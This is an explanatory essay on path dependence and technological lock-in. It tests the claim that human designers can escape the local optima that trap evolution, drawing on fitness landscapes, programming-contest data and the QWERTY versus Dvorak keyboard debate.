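# Path dependence and lock-in in engineered technologies, and what they imply for designed minds

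## The claim that designers escape the traps evolution falls into

A process is path dependent when its outcome depends on the order of earlier events and not only on the merits of the options. Such a process can reach lock-in, where an incumbent technology persists because each user would lose more than they gained by leaving it. Since the 1980s, economists have used the two ideas to ask whether markets can settle on the wrong typewriter keyboard, videotape format or reactor design.

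The same ideas bear on a question about minds. Biological evolution changes brains by small steps, and every step has to survive, so evolution can come to rest on a design that is good only by comparison with its near neighbours. Engineers seem to be free of this. They can throw a design away and start from a blank sheet. Several writers on artificial intelligence (AI) treat that freedom as one reason to expect designed minds to go far beyond human ones. The argument has four steps:

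1. Evolution keeps only those changes that pay at once.
2. The human brain is therefore probably not the best possible design for a mind.
3. Designers do not share this limit.
4. So designed minds can go well beyond the human one.

Different writers supply different parts of the argument. *Plenty of Room Above Us*, a chapter of an online book about machine intelligence, covers the brain's shortcomings and the room for greater intelligence. The chapter calls human intelligence a "narrow, accidental, temporary marker", set by things like how slowly neurons fire and the size of skull that fits through a primate's birth canal. Premise 3 appears most plainly in Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), a long essay on how fast a self-improving AI might grow. Its example is the freely rotating wheel. Wheels are very efficient, but evolution has produced them only a handful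 of times because half a wheel is useless. An engineer can picture the whole wheel before any part of it exists, and so can reach designs that evolution almost never does.

Premise 3 is also the one that the history of technology can test. Eight cases test it: programming contests, the typewriter keyboard, the nuclear reactor, computer hardware and software that must stay backward compatible, the graphics chip and the AI designs that suited it, later designs that competed with those, the training of AI models, and AI systems that search for new algorithms. In each case, somebody with foresight and a budget was looking for something better.

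### A landscape with eight points

Biologists picture evolution as movement over a fitness landscape. Each point on the landscape is a possible design, and its height is how well that design does, which for an organism means how many offspring it leaves. *The Evolution of Fitness Landscapes* (Parks, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces the picture to Ronald Fisher and Sewall Wright in the 1930s. Fisher imagined one smooth hill, while Wright imagined rugged country with many peaks. The argument about designed minds depends on Wright's version.

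Take a machine with three features, each either absent (0) or present (1). There are eight possible machines, and they score as follows.

| Features present | Designs | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 000 | 5 |
| One | 100, 010, 001 | 4 |
| Two | 110, 101, 011 | 3 |
| All three | 111 | 9 |

A hill-climber changes one feature at a time and keeps the change only if the score goes up. If it starts at 000, with all three features off, each possible change lowers the score from 5 to 4, so it stays there. The design 000 is a local optimum, meaning that no single small change improves it, though a better design exists further away. A designer who switches on all three features together goes from 5 to 9 without passing through the worse designs in between. Local search considers only designs a small change (a "tweak") away, while global design can choose any design in the space, making as many changes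 at once as needed (a "leap").

The trap comes from how the features interact. Adding the third feature to 000 lowers the score by one point, while adding it to 110 raises the score by six. According to Parks and colleagues, a landscape of this kind can in general have several peaks only if it contains pairs of changes where each is harmful or helpful depending on whether the other is present. If every feature adds its own fixed amount, there is one peak and a hill-climber will find it.

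If the hill-climber starts at 110 instead, all three of its neighbours are improvements. If it tries 111 first, it ends with a score of 9. If it tries 100 or 010 first, it moves there, and the only way up from there leads to 000 and a score of 5. This is a simple case of path dependence, in which two searchers with the same rule and starting point finish in different places because they tried the neighbours in a different order.

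The toy example makes the designer's search too easy, though, because with three features she can build all eight machines and compare them. With thirty features there are about a billion machines, and with three hundred there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. No designer can check that many, so she needs a theory, an analogy or a lucky guess to pick out the distant peak before she has seen it. Premise 3 therefore combines two abilities, making a large change and knowing which large change to make, and an engineer can easily have one without the other.

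*The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021) gives the human appendix as a possible example of an evolutionary trap. The appendix is easily infected, and before surgery and antibiotics the infection was often fatal, so people might well have done better without one. But a smaller appendix is more prone to infection. If that is right, each step towards losing the appendix makes things worse, so it persists. A genetic engineer could start from the goal, work backwards to the full set of changes, and make them all at once.

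### How slowly evolution climbs

Even where the ground does rise, evolution goes up it slowly. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*, put numbers on this with two standard results from population genetics. Suppose the bearers of a mutation have on average 1 + s times as many children as everybody else. Then the chance that the mutation spreads to the whole population, an event biologists call fixation, is

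chance of fixation ≈ 2s

and if it does spread, the average time it needs is

generations to fixation ≈ 2 ln(N) / s

where N is the size of the population and ln is the natural logarithm. An advantage of 3% is large for a mutation. With s = 0.03 the chance of fixation is 6%, so about 94 times in 100 the improvement simply disappears. In a population of 100,000 the lucky six take about 768 generations, which for humans would be something like 19,000 years. Population size matters little, because only its logarithm enters the formula: half a million individuals need 875 generations. An advantage of 1% in a population of a million needs 2,763.

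A lost mutation can happen again, but not soon. If a given letter of DNA is miscopied once in 100 million births, the same error recurs about once every hundred generations in a population of a million, and the new mutation then faces the same 6% chance.

Mechanisms with several parts are even harder to evolve. Suppose gene B gives a 5% advantage, but only to animals that also carry gene A. If 1% of the population carries A, B's average advantage is 0.05% and its chance of fixation is 0.1%. In practice B spreads only after A is common, and whatever depends on B spreads later still. The 2013 essay adds that many independent mutations can spread at the same time, so the bottleneck is the longest chain of changes in which each needs the one before. Yudkowsky thinks this is why human brains look so much like enlarged chimpanzee brains, even after what was probably a long period of strong selection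 for intelligence.

These formulas apply when s is positive, meaning that the next step goes up. They don't describe the trap, which is the valley between peaks. Climbing the same slope a thousand times faster only gets a climber to the same peak a thousand times sooner. Crossing a valley in one jump depends instead on the chance of making all the necessary changes at once. Suppose the three features of the toy machine were three letters of DNA. At the error rate above, one birth in 10²⁴ would carry all three changes, and a population of a million would wait around 10¹⁸ generations for it. This somewhat overstates the difficulty, because populations can cross valleys in other ways. As Parks and colleagues point out, chance can carry a population through a shallow valley, and a change in the environment can reshape the landscape.

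Yudkowsky contrasts evolution with a human programmer, who can design a mechanism with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon. She can write a part now because a later part will need it, and she can change several interlocking parts together. She can learn from a single failed test, locate a problem, reason about it abstractly, and decide which changes are worth trying. Other people can use the code she posts online, whereas a fox cannot borrow a snake's venom. Planning ahead and changing several parts together let a designer cross a valley of worse intermediate designs. Quick learning, well-aimed changes and copying mostly help her climb faster, and much of design's apparent superiority may be speed of this kind.

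Readers of the 2007 post fairly objected that blind search may be worth doing anyway if each test takes few enough resources, especially for systems too complicated for anyone to reason about. Yudkowsky answered that genetic algorithms, programs that mutate candidate designs and keep the best, do fairly well at shaping a single object or writing a few dozen lines of code, but fail at anything larger. He was judging the software and computers of 2007. His claim can be checked against the last of the eight cases, AI systems that search for algorithms.

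### Is the brain actually stuck?

Premise 1 is true, but it matters only if the landscape is full of traps, and biologists can now measure some real landscapes. *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* (Li, Majic and Westmann, 2026) describes an experiment on one enzyme of the gut bacterium *E. coli*. The experimenters made more than 260,000 variants of the enzyme's gene by genome editing, let the bacteria compete, and recorded which did well. The landscape was very rugged, with many local peaks, but the highest peak was still widely reachable, along many paths that go uphill without crossing a deep valley. Work on other proteins and on the DNA that controls genes has found much the same. In *The adaptive landscapes of three global Escherichia coli transcriptional regulators*, for instance, the peaks lie about as far apart as variants picked at random, so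 they are not clustered in one region that only a few starting points could reach.

The likely reason is that a gene with hundreds of letters has hundreds of possible moves from every point, and it takes only one upward move to escape. At 000 in the toy landscape, there are only three possible moves, and all of them lead down. So the three-feature toy, the usual kind of picture for explaining local optima, makes them look more common than they are.

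It is much less clear how far this carries over to brains. Li and colleagues warn that these maps record growth, or some molecular stand-in for it, in simplified laboratory conditions. A brain also develops through a process in which one gene affects many structures, and they report hints that the landscapes of developmental networks may be highly constrained. Evolution's ability to tune an enzyme very well therefore doesn't show that it can rearrange a cortex.

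Yudkowsky's evidence for premise 2 is mostly psychological. The human brain has some 10¹⁴ processing elements, yet most people cannot multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads, and most fail the Wason selection task, a short logic puzzle, at the first attempt. He admits that no single study shows the human mind to be badly designed and that the impression comes from long acquaintance with the field, so it is a judgement, though not an unusual one.

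Bostrom and colleagues separate several reasons why an organism might lack a useful trait. Evolution may have got stuck on a local optimum. It may not have had time, since a mutation with a 0.1% fitness advantage needs about 9,200 generations to spread from one carrier in ten thousand to half the population. Or evolution may be unable to produce the trait at all, as with diamond teeth and silicon chips. Sometimes the trait's drawbacks outweighed its benefits. The human brain is 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of its energy, and a newborn's head has to fit through the pelvis. For a hunter-gatherer short of food, the present brain may have been a good compromise, even though it is poor at arithmetic.

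This affects how much the argument depends on premise 3. A designer with silicon and a power station is free of the limits that food supply and the birth canal place on human brains. Even if she searched exactly as evolution does, one tweak at a time, she could still end up well above the human level, because she starts from different materials. So if premise 3 turned out to be false, conclusion 4 might still hold on other grounds, though no longer because designers can go where they like in the space of designs.

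### Two ways for engineers to repeat the feat

Engineers might also choose not to use their freedom. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, distinguish two arguments from evolution to AI on this basis. In the argument from evolutionary algorithms, engineers repeat evolution's method of mutation, testing and selection on fast computers. In the argument from problem difficulty, engineers may use any method, and the fact that a blind process produced intelligence shows only that the problem cannot be extremely hard.

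Both versions assume that intelligence was not extremely hard for evolution to produce, and Shulman and Bostrom spend much of the paper explaining why this is less obvious than it sounds. Every evolved civilisation will find that evolution succeeded on its own planet, even if it fails on nearly all others. Its success on Earth is therefore weak evidence about the odds, and estimating them requires other evidence, such as the separate evolution of clever behaviour in octopuses and crows.

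Repeating evolution by brute force would also take a vast amount of computation. Shulman and Bostrom's estimate starts from 10²⁵ neurons alive at any time over a billion years, which is 10²⁴ in insects, raised tenfold to allow for all other animals. Simulating that in one year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second, depending on how detailed the simulated neurons are. The fastest supercomputer of the day managed 10¹⁶. Engineers could do far better than a faithful replay. They would not need to evolve immune systems, and they could notice when the search was stuck on a local optimum and get it out by making it explore more widely or by setting a smoother series of tests. Shulman and Bostrom could not say how much computation this would avoid, but it might be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude.

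The other version has a gap that matters more here. It assumes that engineers can solve any problem that was not too hard for evolution, and Shulman and Bostrom point out that support for this assumption has to come from outside the evolutionary argument. The fossil record doesn't show what engineers can do, so we need to look at the history of engineering, including typewriters and reactors.

### How a technology gets stuck

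A hill-climber stays at 000 because its search doesn't reach 111. Human engineers can often see the better design, yet the technology still doesn't change. The usual explanation is increasing returns, which means that a technology becomes more attractive as more people adopt it. A telephone network with a million subscribers is worth joining because a new subscriber can call all of them. A rival network with better sound but no subscribers is worth nothing to the first person who joins, though it might be worth a great deal to everyone if everyone switched.

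Something similar happens in biology, and Bostrom and colleagues give the peacock's tail as an example. Peacocks as a species would probably do better with a less burdensome way of showing off their health, but a peacock that grows a modest tail finds no mate, so no individual can make the change alone. The designer in the toy landscape avoids this problem because she controls all three switches. Global design depends on having a single chooser like her, but in technology there often is none, because in a market different people control the switches.

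Page (2006) argues in *Path Dependence* that increasing returns are neither necessary nor sufficient for path dependence, which can also come from constraints, as when one city's airport takes the land or money that another project needed. He also distinguishes between history affecting what happens in a given year and history affecting where things settle in the long run. A gold strike in California influenced which parts of the American West filled up first in the 1850s, but people would have gone west sooner or later anyway. The same distinction applies to technologies. Spending twenty years on an inferior design is wasteful, but it is a much weaker objection to premise 3 than being stuck with one permanently.

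In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, two economists who doubt that markets often get stuck on bad products, distinguish three degrees of path dependence. In first-degree path dependence, an early choice lasts but does no harm. For example, a child parts his hair on the left one morning and does so for life, and the right would have been no better. In second-degree path dependence, the choice turns out badly, though nobody could have known it would, and the result is regrettable and expensive to change. In third-degree path dependence, people took the worse option, or stay with it now, even though a better one was available and somebody knew or could have known that it was better. Only the third degree involves a failure of choice, because only there could anyone have chosen better given what they knew or could have known.

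Liebowitz and Margolis illustrate these degrees with the contest between two home videotape formats, Sony's Beta and JVC's VHS. If the formats were equally good and chance picked VHS, the case is first-degree. If Beta later proved better in ways that nobody could foresee, it is second-degree. If most buyers preferred Beta from the start but bought VHS because they expected others to, it is third-degree. They conclude that the outcome was neither second- nor third-degree. The formats were nearly the same technically, except that VHS's larger cassette allowed a longer playing time. When Beta reached two hours, VHS reached four. Buyers wanted to record whole films and football games, and within months of its American launch in 1977, VHS was outselling Beta, which had been on sale for two years.

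Liebowitz and Margolis set a high bar for third-degree path dependence. If getting everyone to agree on a switch would cost more than the switch would bring, they count the old technology's survival as efficient. By that standard, almost any lasting lock-in counts as efficient, because the fact that nobody has organised a switch suggests that it would have cost too much. Economists can reasonably disagree about whether this is a real insight or only a result of how the costs are counted.

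Premise 3, however, concerns where designers end up, whether or not they are to blame. In second-degree path dependence, engineers are on a low peak through no fault of their own because they could not see the higher one, like the hill-climber at 000. In third-degree path dependence, engineers can see the higher peak but don't move to it. Evolution never faces this second trap because it has no foresight. Both cases count against the claim that designers can move freely among possible designs, but first-degree path dependence does not, since it is harmless.

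A technology that has stopped improving may be stuck short of the best possible design, or it may have reached a limit that no design can pass. No heat engine working between two given temperatures can beat the efficiency that Sadi Carnot derived in 1824, so an engineer who stops close to that limit has little efficiency left to gain. Evolution gets close to such limits too. The rotating enzyme ATP synthase, Yudkowsky's own example of a natural wheel, may be near perfect efficiency. Tweaking a design can't show whether it is stuck or at a limit, because every tweak fails in both cases. Only a proof of the limit or the discovery of a better design can settle the question.

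### Terms for the AI cases, and four questions

Several of the cases concern neural networks, the kind of program behind nearly all current AI. A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence, into an output through a long series of simple arithmetic operations, mostly multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by are called weights, and a large network has many billions of them. A training procedure sets the weights automatically. It shows the network examples, measures the error, and changes every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it, a form of local search called gradient descent. People choose the architecture, the fixed plan that specifies which operations the network performs, in what order and on what inputs. Anyone making a claim about what "designers" can do therefore needs to specify whether it concerns the architecture, which people designed, or the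 weights, which local search found.

The same four questions go to every case:

1. Did an early accident decide the outcome?
2. Was a better alternative known and available?
3. What held the incumbent in place?
4. What did leaving it cost?

If there was no accident and no better alternative, the technology probably won on merit, and we learn little about traps from the case. If a better alternative existed but nobody knew of it, it is worth finding out how close the designers' search came to it. If they knew of it and stayed with what they had, the third question is whether the obstacle was technical or lay in other people's habits and investments, which a lone designer with no customers could ignore. The fourth question, the switching cost, matters most where somebody did switch, because it helps show how many designers could have done the same.

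## Programming contests: how engineers search when they can copy the leader

Between 1998 and 2012 the software company MathWorks ran 19 week-long online programming contests. Contestants wrote programs in MATLAB, the company's own language, and could submit as many as they liked. After scoring each entry, MathWorks published the score, the code and the author's username, so contestants could see and copy one another's work. The average contest drew 120 contestants and about 2,400 entries. Prizes were things like a branded T-shirt, so people competed mainly for reputation. In *Innovation and cumulative culture through tweaks and leaps in online programming contests*, Miu, Gulley and colleagues (2018) analysed the 47,967 entries as a record of how a group of people looks for a better design.

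All the contest problems, which included packing bins, routing freight, folding proteins and solving Sudoku, were NP-complete. Suppose a haulier has 100 parcels and wants to know whether any selection of them weighs exactly two tonnes. Checking a proposed selection takes a minute of addition, but finding one that works is much harder because there are about 10³⁰ selections. A computer that tested a billion every second would need some 40 trillion years to try them all. There are shortcuts, but when the contests ran nobody knew of one that stayed fast on every large case. A problem is NP-complete if its answers are quick to check and a fast method for solving it would also give a fast method for every other problem whose answers are quick to check.

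Contestants therefore relied on heuristics, methods that find good answers but not necessarily the best one. Nobody could calculate the best possible program in advance, and there was nearly always something left to improve. Programs were scored mostly on the quality of their answers and their speed, with a smaller penalty for complicated code. On average, the best program in a contest scored 40 times better than the first one submitted.

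### What tweaks and leaps were worth

Miu and colleagues measured how alike two programs were by counting the lines they shared:

similarity = 2 × (lines in common) / (total lines in both programs)

Two 100-line programs that share 90 lines have a similarity of 0.9. Half of all entries had a similarity above 0.9 to the program leading when they were submitted. At least half the lines were new in only 3.8% of entries. Contestants submitted 21.7 million lines of code, but only 483,173 distinct ones, so each distinct line appeared 45 times on average.

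About 6% of entries in the contest study beat the current leader. Most of these were "tweaks", close copies of the old leader with something improved. A few were "leaps", which shared almost nothing with the old leader, and there was little in between.

| | Tweaks | Leaps |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio among all entries | 2 or 3 | 1 |
| Ratio among entries that took the lead | 16 | 1 |
| Mean gain when successful | 0.0003 | 0.0033 |
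| Standard deviation of that gain | 0.0022 | 0.0171 |

Gains are measured on a scale common to all the contests. Successful leaps gained 0.0033 on average, 11 times the 0.0003 gained by successful tweaks, but there were 16 successful tweaks for every successful leap. Tweaks therefore added 0.0048 for every 0.0033 added by leaps. Leaps supplied about two fifths of the progress, although they made up only one in 17 of the entries that took the lead.

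That share is a rough estimate. The standard deviations are several times larger than the means, so a few very large gains account for much of the average, and a true share of a quarter or a half wouldn't be surprising. The sum also credits each gain to the entry that made it. If a leap opens a new approach and forty tweaks then refine it, the tweaks get credit for gains that only the leap made possible.

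If every entry was either a tweak or a leap, the same figures imply that about one tweak in 12 or 13 took the lead, compared with one leap in 70 to 95. Among entries that did not take the lead, those least like the leader tended to have the worst scores.

This bears on the claim that engineers, unlike evolution, can go anywhere in the space of designs. Every contestant was free to discard the leading program and start again, and many did. But global design also requires knowing which distant program will be better, and contestants mostly lacked that knowledge. A success rate of around 1% is far better than chance, since hundreds of lines of random code would almost never run, but it is far lower than it would be if contestants could identify the better programs in advance.

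### Why copying the leader is sensible and can still go wrong

By the fourth day, the leading program already contains the work of many people. Entries drew on an average of 49 original sources, meaning earlier entries that first introduced some line of the code, and successful entries used lines from 19 different contestants. Nine entries in ten copied directly from five or fewer recent programs, but those programs had copied from others, and so on back to the start of the contest. A contestant with one free evening can therefore get all of this work by copying the leader, but would have to beat it alone if they started afresh.

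The rewards also favor tweaks over leaps. A tweak has roughly an 8% chance of taking the lead, compared with roughly 1% for a leap. Even a successful leap may not keep its author in front for long, because the code is public and a rival can copy it, add a tweak and take the lead.

For the group, however, each submitted leap added about 1.4 to 2 times as much progress on average as each tweak, based on the chance of success multiplied by the average gain. A failed entry didn't lower the group's best score, since everyone could still copy the old leader. Leaps probably took much longer to write, and the study didn't record hours, so these figures don't show that people should have leapt more. But most of the benefit of a leap went to other people, while its author lost the time if it failed, so one would expect too few leaps. In *No pain, no gain* (2018), a University of St Andrews press release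 about the study, the researchers draw a similar lesson for science funding, that big advances come only to those who accept a risk of spectacular failure.

The group can also abandon a good idea too early. Suppose a mature program scores 80 points and can never get past 85, while a new one scores 60 today but would reach 95 after fifty tweaks. Anyone with an evening to spend will tweak the program that scores 80, so the new one stays at 60 and looks like a failure. Miu and colleagues warn that contestants neglect new ideas that don't lead immediately. They compare this to the "Concorde fallacy", continuing a project because of what has already been invested in it. The comparison is a little unfair to the contestants, since past work on the leading program does make it a better place to start.

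As the contests went on, the programs became more alike. Miu and colleagues divided each contest into a hundred successive batches of entries and counted the distinct lines in each batch. Their statistical model estimated that this count fell by about 14% with every tenth of the contest, or roughly three quarters from beginning to end.

We can't tell from these data whether any contest finished on an inferior approach, because nobody knows the best possible score. There are hints both ways. In the 2009 Colour Bridge contest, the group went back to an approach it had dropped, so that approach could evidently still have been improved when people first left it. In the 2007 Peg Solitaire contest, contestants moved in turn through three quite different kinds of program. Once a new kind had taken the lead, people could copy it straight away, and they lost almost nothing by leaving the old program.

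### Evolution is not a pure hill-climber either

A contest week looks a good deal like evolution, with its copying, small changes, selection by score and long quiet stretches between jumps. *The molecular origins of evolutionary innovations* (Wagner, 2011) describes several evolutionary methods that are better than climbing one step at a time, so the resemblance doesn't mean that the engineers were reduced to a crude method.

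One is neutral change, genetic change that doesn't affect how well the organism does. Wagner's main example is metabolism, the set of chemical reactions by which a cell turns food into the molecules it needs. Biochemists know more than 5,000 such reactions, and any one organism has genes for only some of them. Wagner and his collaborators started with a set of reactions that lets a cell live on glucose, added or deleted one at random, and used a computer model to check that the cell could still live on glucose. They repeated this step many times. Two metabolisms that both work on glucose can differ in more than 70% of their reactions and still be linked by a chain of working metabolisms.

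This wandering matters because it lets a population keep coming across new abilities without ever having to get worse. Wagner's group took pairs of metabolisms on the same network and compared the new abilities each could easily reach, such as living on a different food. For most pairs, most of those abilities were near only one of the two metabolisms. In the toy landscape, a fourth switch with no effect of its own could free the stuck hill-climber if turning it on made one of the other three helpful.

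*How Does Evolution Escape Local Maxima*, an Overcoming Bias blog post on this work, points out that the escape is easy only if populations can easily make neutral moves. Wagner's metabolic results also come from a model, though its predictions mostly agree with experiments. Still, the results make it less convincing that a creature would be stuck at a local maximum.

Evolution also makes a kind of leap through recombination, which mixes parents' genes so that offspring can differ from either parent at many places at once. In a separate article on proteins and the circuits that control genes, Wagner reports that recombination changes the genetic text more than single mutations do, yet disrupts its function much less. Biologists don't fully understand why. Among the programmers' entries, by contrast, those that changed most usually did worst.

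The third method is to reuse old parts for a new job. Chemists first made the pesticide pentachlorophenol in 1936, and the bacterium *Sphingomonas chlorophenolica* can now digest it in four steps. Its pathway combines existing enzymes, some that already dealt with natural chlorine compounds and one from the breakdown of an ordinary amino acid. Bacteria can also pick up genes from one another more readily than animals can, so a microbe can sometimes acquire its neighbour's ability to digest a chemical. The urea cycle, which land animals use to turn poisonous ammonia into something they can excrete, likewise combines five reactions that already existed.

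Similarly, successful leaps in the contests copied directly from an average of three recent programs, compared with two for successful tweaks. Miu and colleagues think this suggests that many leaps put old code to a new use. So even the most original winners were rarely written from scratch.

Biological and technological change still differ. *Transition Processes in Technological Systems*, a review that compares the two, names intention as a key difference, because engineers change things for a purpose and markets select among the results, while biological variation is random. In the contests, another difference probably mattered as much. A programmer can spend two evenings on code that doesn't run, and it does no harm, because she submits nothing until it works. Her bad intermediate versions are protected from competition, while an organism's are not. That protection helps engineers cross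 deep valleys, and the successful leaps, perhaps seven or so in an average contest, are evidence that they do.

### Would a second run end in the same place?

The biologist Stephen Jay Gould argued in 1989 that if someone rewound the tape of life and played it again, life would turn out radically different. In *Are Technologies Inevitable*, Clancy (2022) similarly asks whether people would still end up with wheels, steam engines and computers if history restarted shortly after the first humans.

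Clancy first builds a case for strong path dependence. Small-scale versions of the replay show a noticeable effect. The space of possible technologies is also probably huge, because new technologies are largely combinations of old ones. The essay *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* describes a 1998 model by the economist Martin Weitzman in which researchers pair existing ideas and some of the pairs yield a new idea. A hundred ideas make 4,950 pairs. If one pair in a hundred works, there are soon about 150 ideas and 11,175 pairs, and the number of untried combinations grows far beyond what anyone could try. Inventors explore this space haphazardly, so they find only some of the possible technologies. A few of those get an early lead, often by luck, and that lead then reinforces itself.

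The contests support the last step of this argument best. Half of all entries were near-copies of the program leading at the time, which is how an early lead grows. But the contests can't show whether an early accident decided which approach won, because each had its own problem and ran only once. Testing that would require giving the same problem to several separate groups and seeing whether they converged.

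Clancy then gives reasons why path dependence has limits. The space may be vast but its useful part small, as may be true in biology. Everyone faces the same regularities of nature and can discover them by many routes. In some models, inventors who can survey the landscape produce exponential growth even though the useful share of combinations shrinks as the total grows. Wagner's review gives some biological evidence that different routes lead to similar results, with different mechanisms serving the same function. Antifreeze proteins evolved several times, and organisms turn carbon dioxide into living matter through at least three quite different chemical cycles.

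The most important of Clancy's limits here is that human inventors can survey the possibilities much more widely than evolution can. An engineer can reject a bridge design on paper without building it, and a chemist can rule out a reaction that would break a law of thermodynamics without trying it. If inventors can survey widely enough, their starting point matters less.

How well engineers can predict a design's performance depends on how good their theories are. Contestants could think about an algorithm before writing it, but nearly all their leaps still failed. For hard problems like these, theory is poor at predicting which heuristic will do best on a given set of cases, and the reliable test is to run the program. Bridge designers, by contrast, have a good theory of structures. Surveying is therefore a strong reply to path dependence in mature fields and a weaker one where people still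 learn what works by trying it.

Clancy concludes that path dependence is "probably quite strong, but not without limits". Accidents can change the timing, order and details of technologies, but the major paradigms probably arrive eventually. This is close to Page's distinction between history that affects a given year and history that affects where things settle. Clancy's conclusion seems about right, though the claim about major paradigms rests more on judgement than on experimental evidence.

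### One week, a fixed goal and no new functions

The contests were an unusually clean setting, but some of what made them clean also affects the result. Each lasted only a week, so a new approach that needed a month of development had no chance, and the figures probably understate what engineers can do with more time and a salary. From 2004 on, MathWorks also hid everyone's code for the first two days, and Miu and colleagues left those days out to keep the contests comparable. The ratio of tweaks to leaps therefore excludes a period when people had no leader to copy and may well have tried more varied designs.

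Another weakness of the similarity measure is that it counts lines of text, so it classes a brilliant idea that changes three lines as a tweak and a dull rewrite of the whole program as a leap. Miu and colleagues argue convincingly that shared lines are a reliable sign of shared ancestry, but a program can descend from another and still use a different idea.

Every program also had to do the task that MathWorks had set, so nobody could win by inventing one that did something else. Miu and colleagues suggest that this may be why diversity fell, since much of the variety in technology outside the contests may come from inventions that do something new. Erwin (2017), in *The topology of evolutionary novelty and innovation in macroevolution*, makes a similar objection to describing evolution as a search. A search takes place in a space that already exists, but some of the most important changes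 in the history of life created new spaces. The contests can show how well engineers find good solutions to a fixed task, but not how often they invent something that does a new one.

The programs also had no users. No company had trained its staff on the leading entry or built other products around it, so everybody could drop it for a better one the next day.

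## The QWERTY keyboard

The standard English-language keyboard, called QWERTY after the first six letters of its top row, dates from the 1870s. It became economists' favourite example of lock-in because a typist who has spent months learning one layout can't switch overnight as the MATLAB contestants could, and neither can the office that hires her. Economists disagree about whether people still use QWERTY because it is good or only because everybody else does.

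### David's account

The economic historian Paul David started the argument with *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985). In David's account, the Milwaukee printer Christopher Latham Sholes applied for a typewriter patent in 1867. Pressing a key on his machine swung a metal typebar up against the underside of the paper. Bars struck in quick succession tended to clash and jam, and the typist couldn't see the page, so she might discover the jam only after printing a string of repeated letters. Sholes began with an alphabetical keyboard and spent about six years rearranging it by trial and error to reduce the clashes. In 1873 the arms maker E. Remington and Sons took over production, and its mechanics made the last adjustments.

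QWERTY's early lead was tiny. The typewriter cost $125, the business nearly went bankrupt in 1878, and the United States probably had no more than about 5,000 QWERTY machines at the start of the 1880s. Some rival typewriters had no typebars, so their keyboards didn't need to keep typebars from clashing. Two of them, the Hammond and the Blickensderfer, used an "Ideal" keyboard with the letters DHIATENSOR in the home row, which can spell over 70% of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of typewriters without typebars began offering QWERTY too.

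David's explanation is touch typing, which appeared in the late 1880s and which its first teachers adapted to the Remington. It created three conditions that together produced lock-in:

- Technical interrelatedness: a typewriter is useful only with a typist who knows its layout, so an office that bought an Ideal machine also needed an Ideal typist.
- Economies of scale: each new QWERTY typist made QWERTY machines more attractive to employers, and each new machine made QWERTY a safer choice for the next student.
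- Quasi-irreversible investment: a typist could not convert her training to another layout without starting again.

Manufacturers could change their keyboards cheaply, so they matched them to the layout typists already knew. Employers had little reason to pay for retraining, since a typist could take the new skill to another firm.

David compares the process to drawing balls from an urn. The urn starts with one red ball and one blue, and each ball drawn at random is returned with another of the same colour. If the first draw is red, the chance of red on the second is two thirds. In this simple version, the early draws largely fix the final proportions. If the leading colour gains a strong enough extra advantage, as in the economist Brian Arthur's model of competing technologies, one colour eventually makes up almost all the balls, but nobody can predict which.

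A layout can win this way without being a bad one, so to support his claim that the industry had settled on "the wrong system", David had to compare QWERTY with a better keyboard. He used the layout that August Dvorak, a professor at the University of Washington, patented with W. L. Dealey in 1936. It puts the vowels under the left hand and the most common consonants under the right, so the hands tend to alternate. David cited wartime US Navy experiments in which retraining typists on it paid for itself within ten days of full-time work.

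### Who tested the Dvorak keyboard

In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), Liebowitz and Margolis replied that there was virtually no evidence that QWERTY was inferior. In *Typing Errors*, published in Reason in 1996, they described their search for the Navy study cited as evidence. They couldn't find it in several libraries and archives, but eventually found a copy with a group of Dvorak enthusiasts in a Vermont farmhouse.

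The Navy had retrained 14 typists on Dvorak machines, and after 83 hours their average speed had risen from 32 to 56 words a minute, a gain of 75%. A second group of 18 received further training on QWERTY and improved by 28%, from a starting speed of 29 words a minute. But the experimenters compared the Dvorak group's first test with its last, while for the QWERTY group they compared the average of the first four tests with the average of the last four. Learners improve between tests, so averaging raises the starting score and lowers the final one. Liebowitz and Margolis calculated that averaging the starting scores alone cut the QWERTY group's measured gain by almost half. According to Earle Strong, a professor at Pennsylvania State University, Lieutenant Commander August Dvorak, who owned the patent on the Dvorak keyboard, ran the experiment.

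The ten-day figure was also hard to believe. David's point about employers explains why a firm might refuse to pay for training that takes years to recoup, but not why firms would turn down an investment they could recover in ten days, before the typist was likely to leave.

Strong ran his own test in 1956 for the General Services Administration, the US government's purchasing agency. Ten experienced typists needed well over 25 days of practice at four hours a day on the Dvorak keyboard to regain their old speeds. They then trained alongside ten QWERTY typists of matched skill, and the QWERTY group improved faster. Smaller studies found similar retraining times. At Western Electric in 1973, six typists were 2.6% faster than before after 104 hours on Dvorak. At Oregon State University in 1978, typists had recovered up to 97.6% of their old speed after 100 hours.

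Twenty typists is a small sample, and all of them already knew QWERTY. Such tests measure how hard it is to switch from QWERTY, not how the layouts compare for beginners. Time magazine reported that children at the University of Chicago's school learned twice as fast on Dvorak machines. But Dvorak's own studies compared pupils at that school with students at ordinary high schools, and the two groups differed in age and took different tests, so the studies don't settle which layout is better for beginners.

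Dvorak is probably only modestly faster than QWERTY. The economic historian Douglas Puffert reports that the ergonomic studies cited by Liebowitz and Margolis put its advantage at 2% to 6%, and that the ergonomics expert Donald Norman estimates it at about 10%. If a typist spends 100 hours relearning, becomes 5% faster, and types for two hours a day, she saves nearly six minutes a day and recovers the 100 hours after about 1,050 working days, or some four years. With a 10% gain, it takes a little over two years. An adult who stays with QWERTY is therefore making a sensible choice, even if she believes that Dvorak is better.

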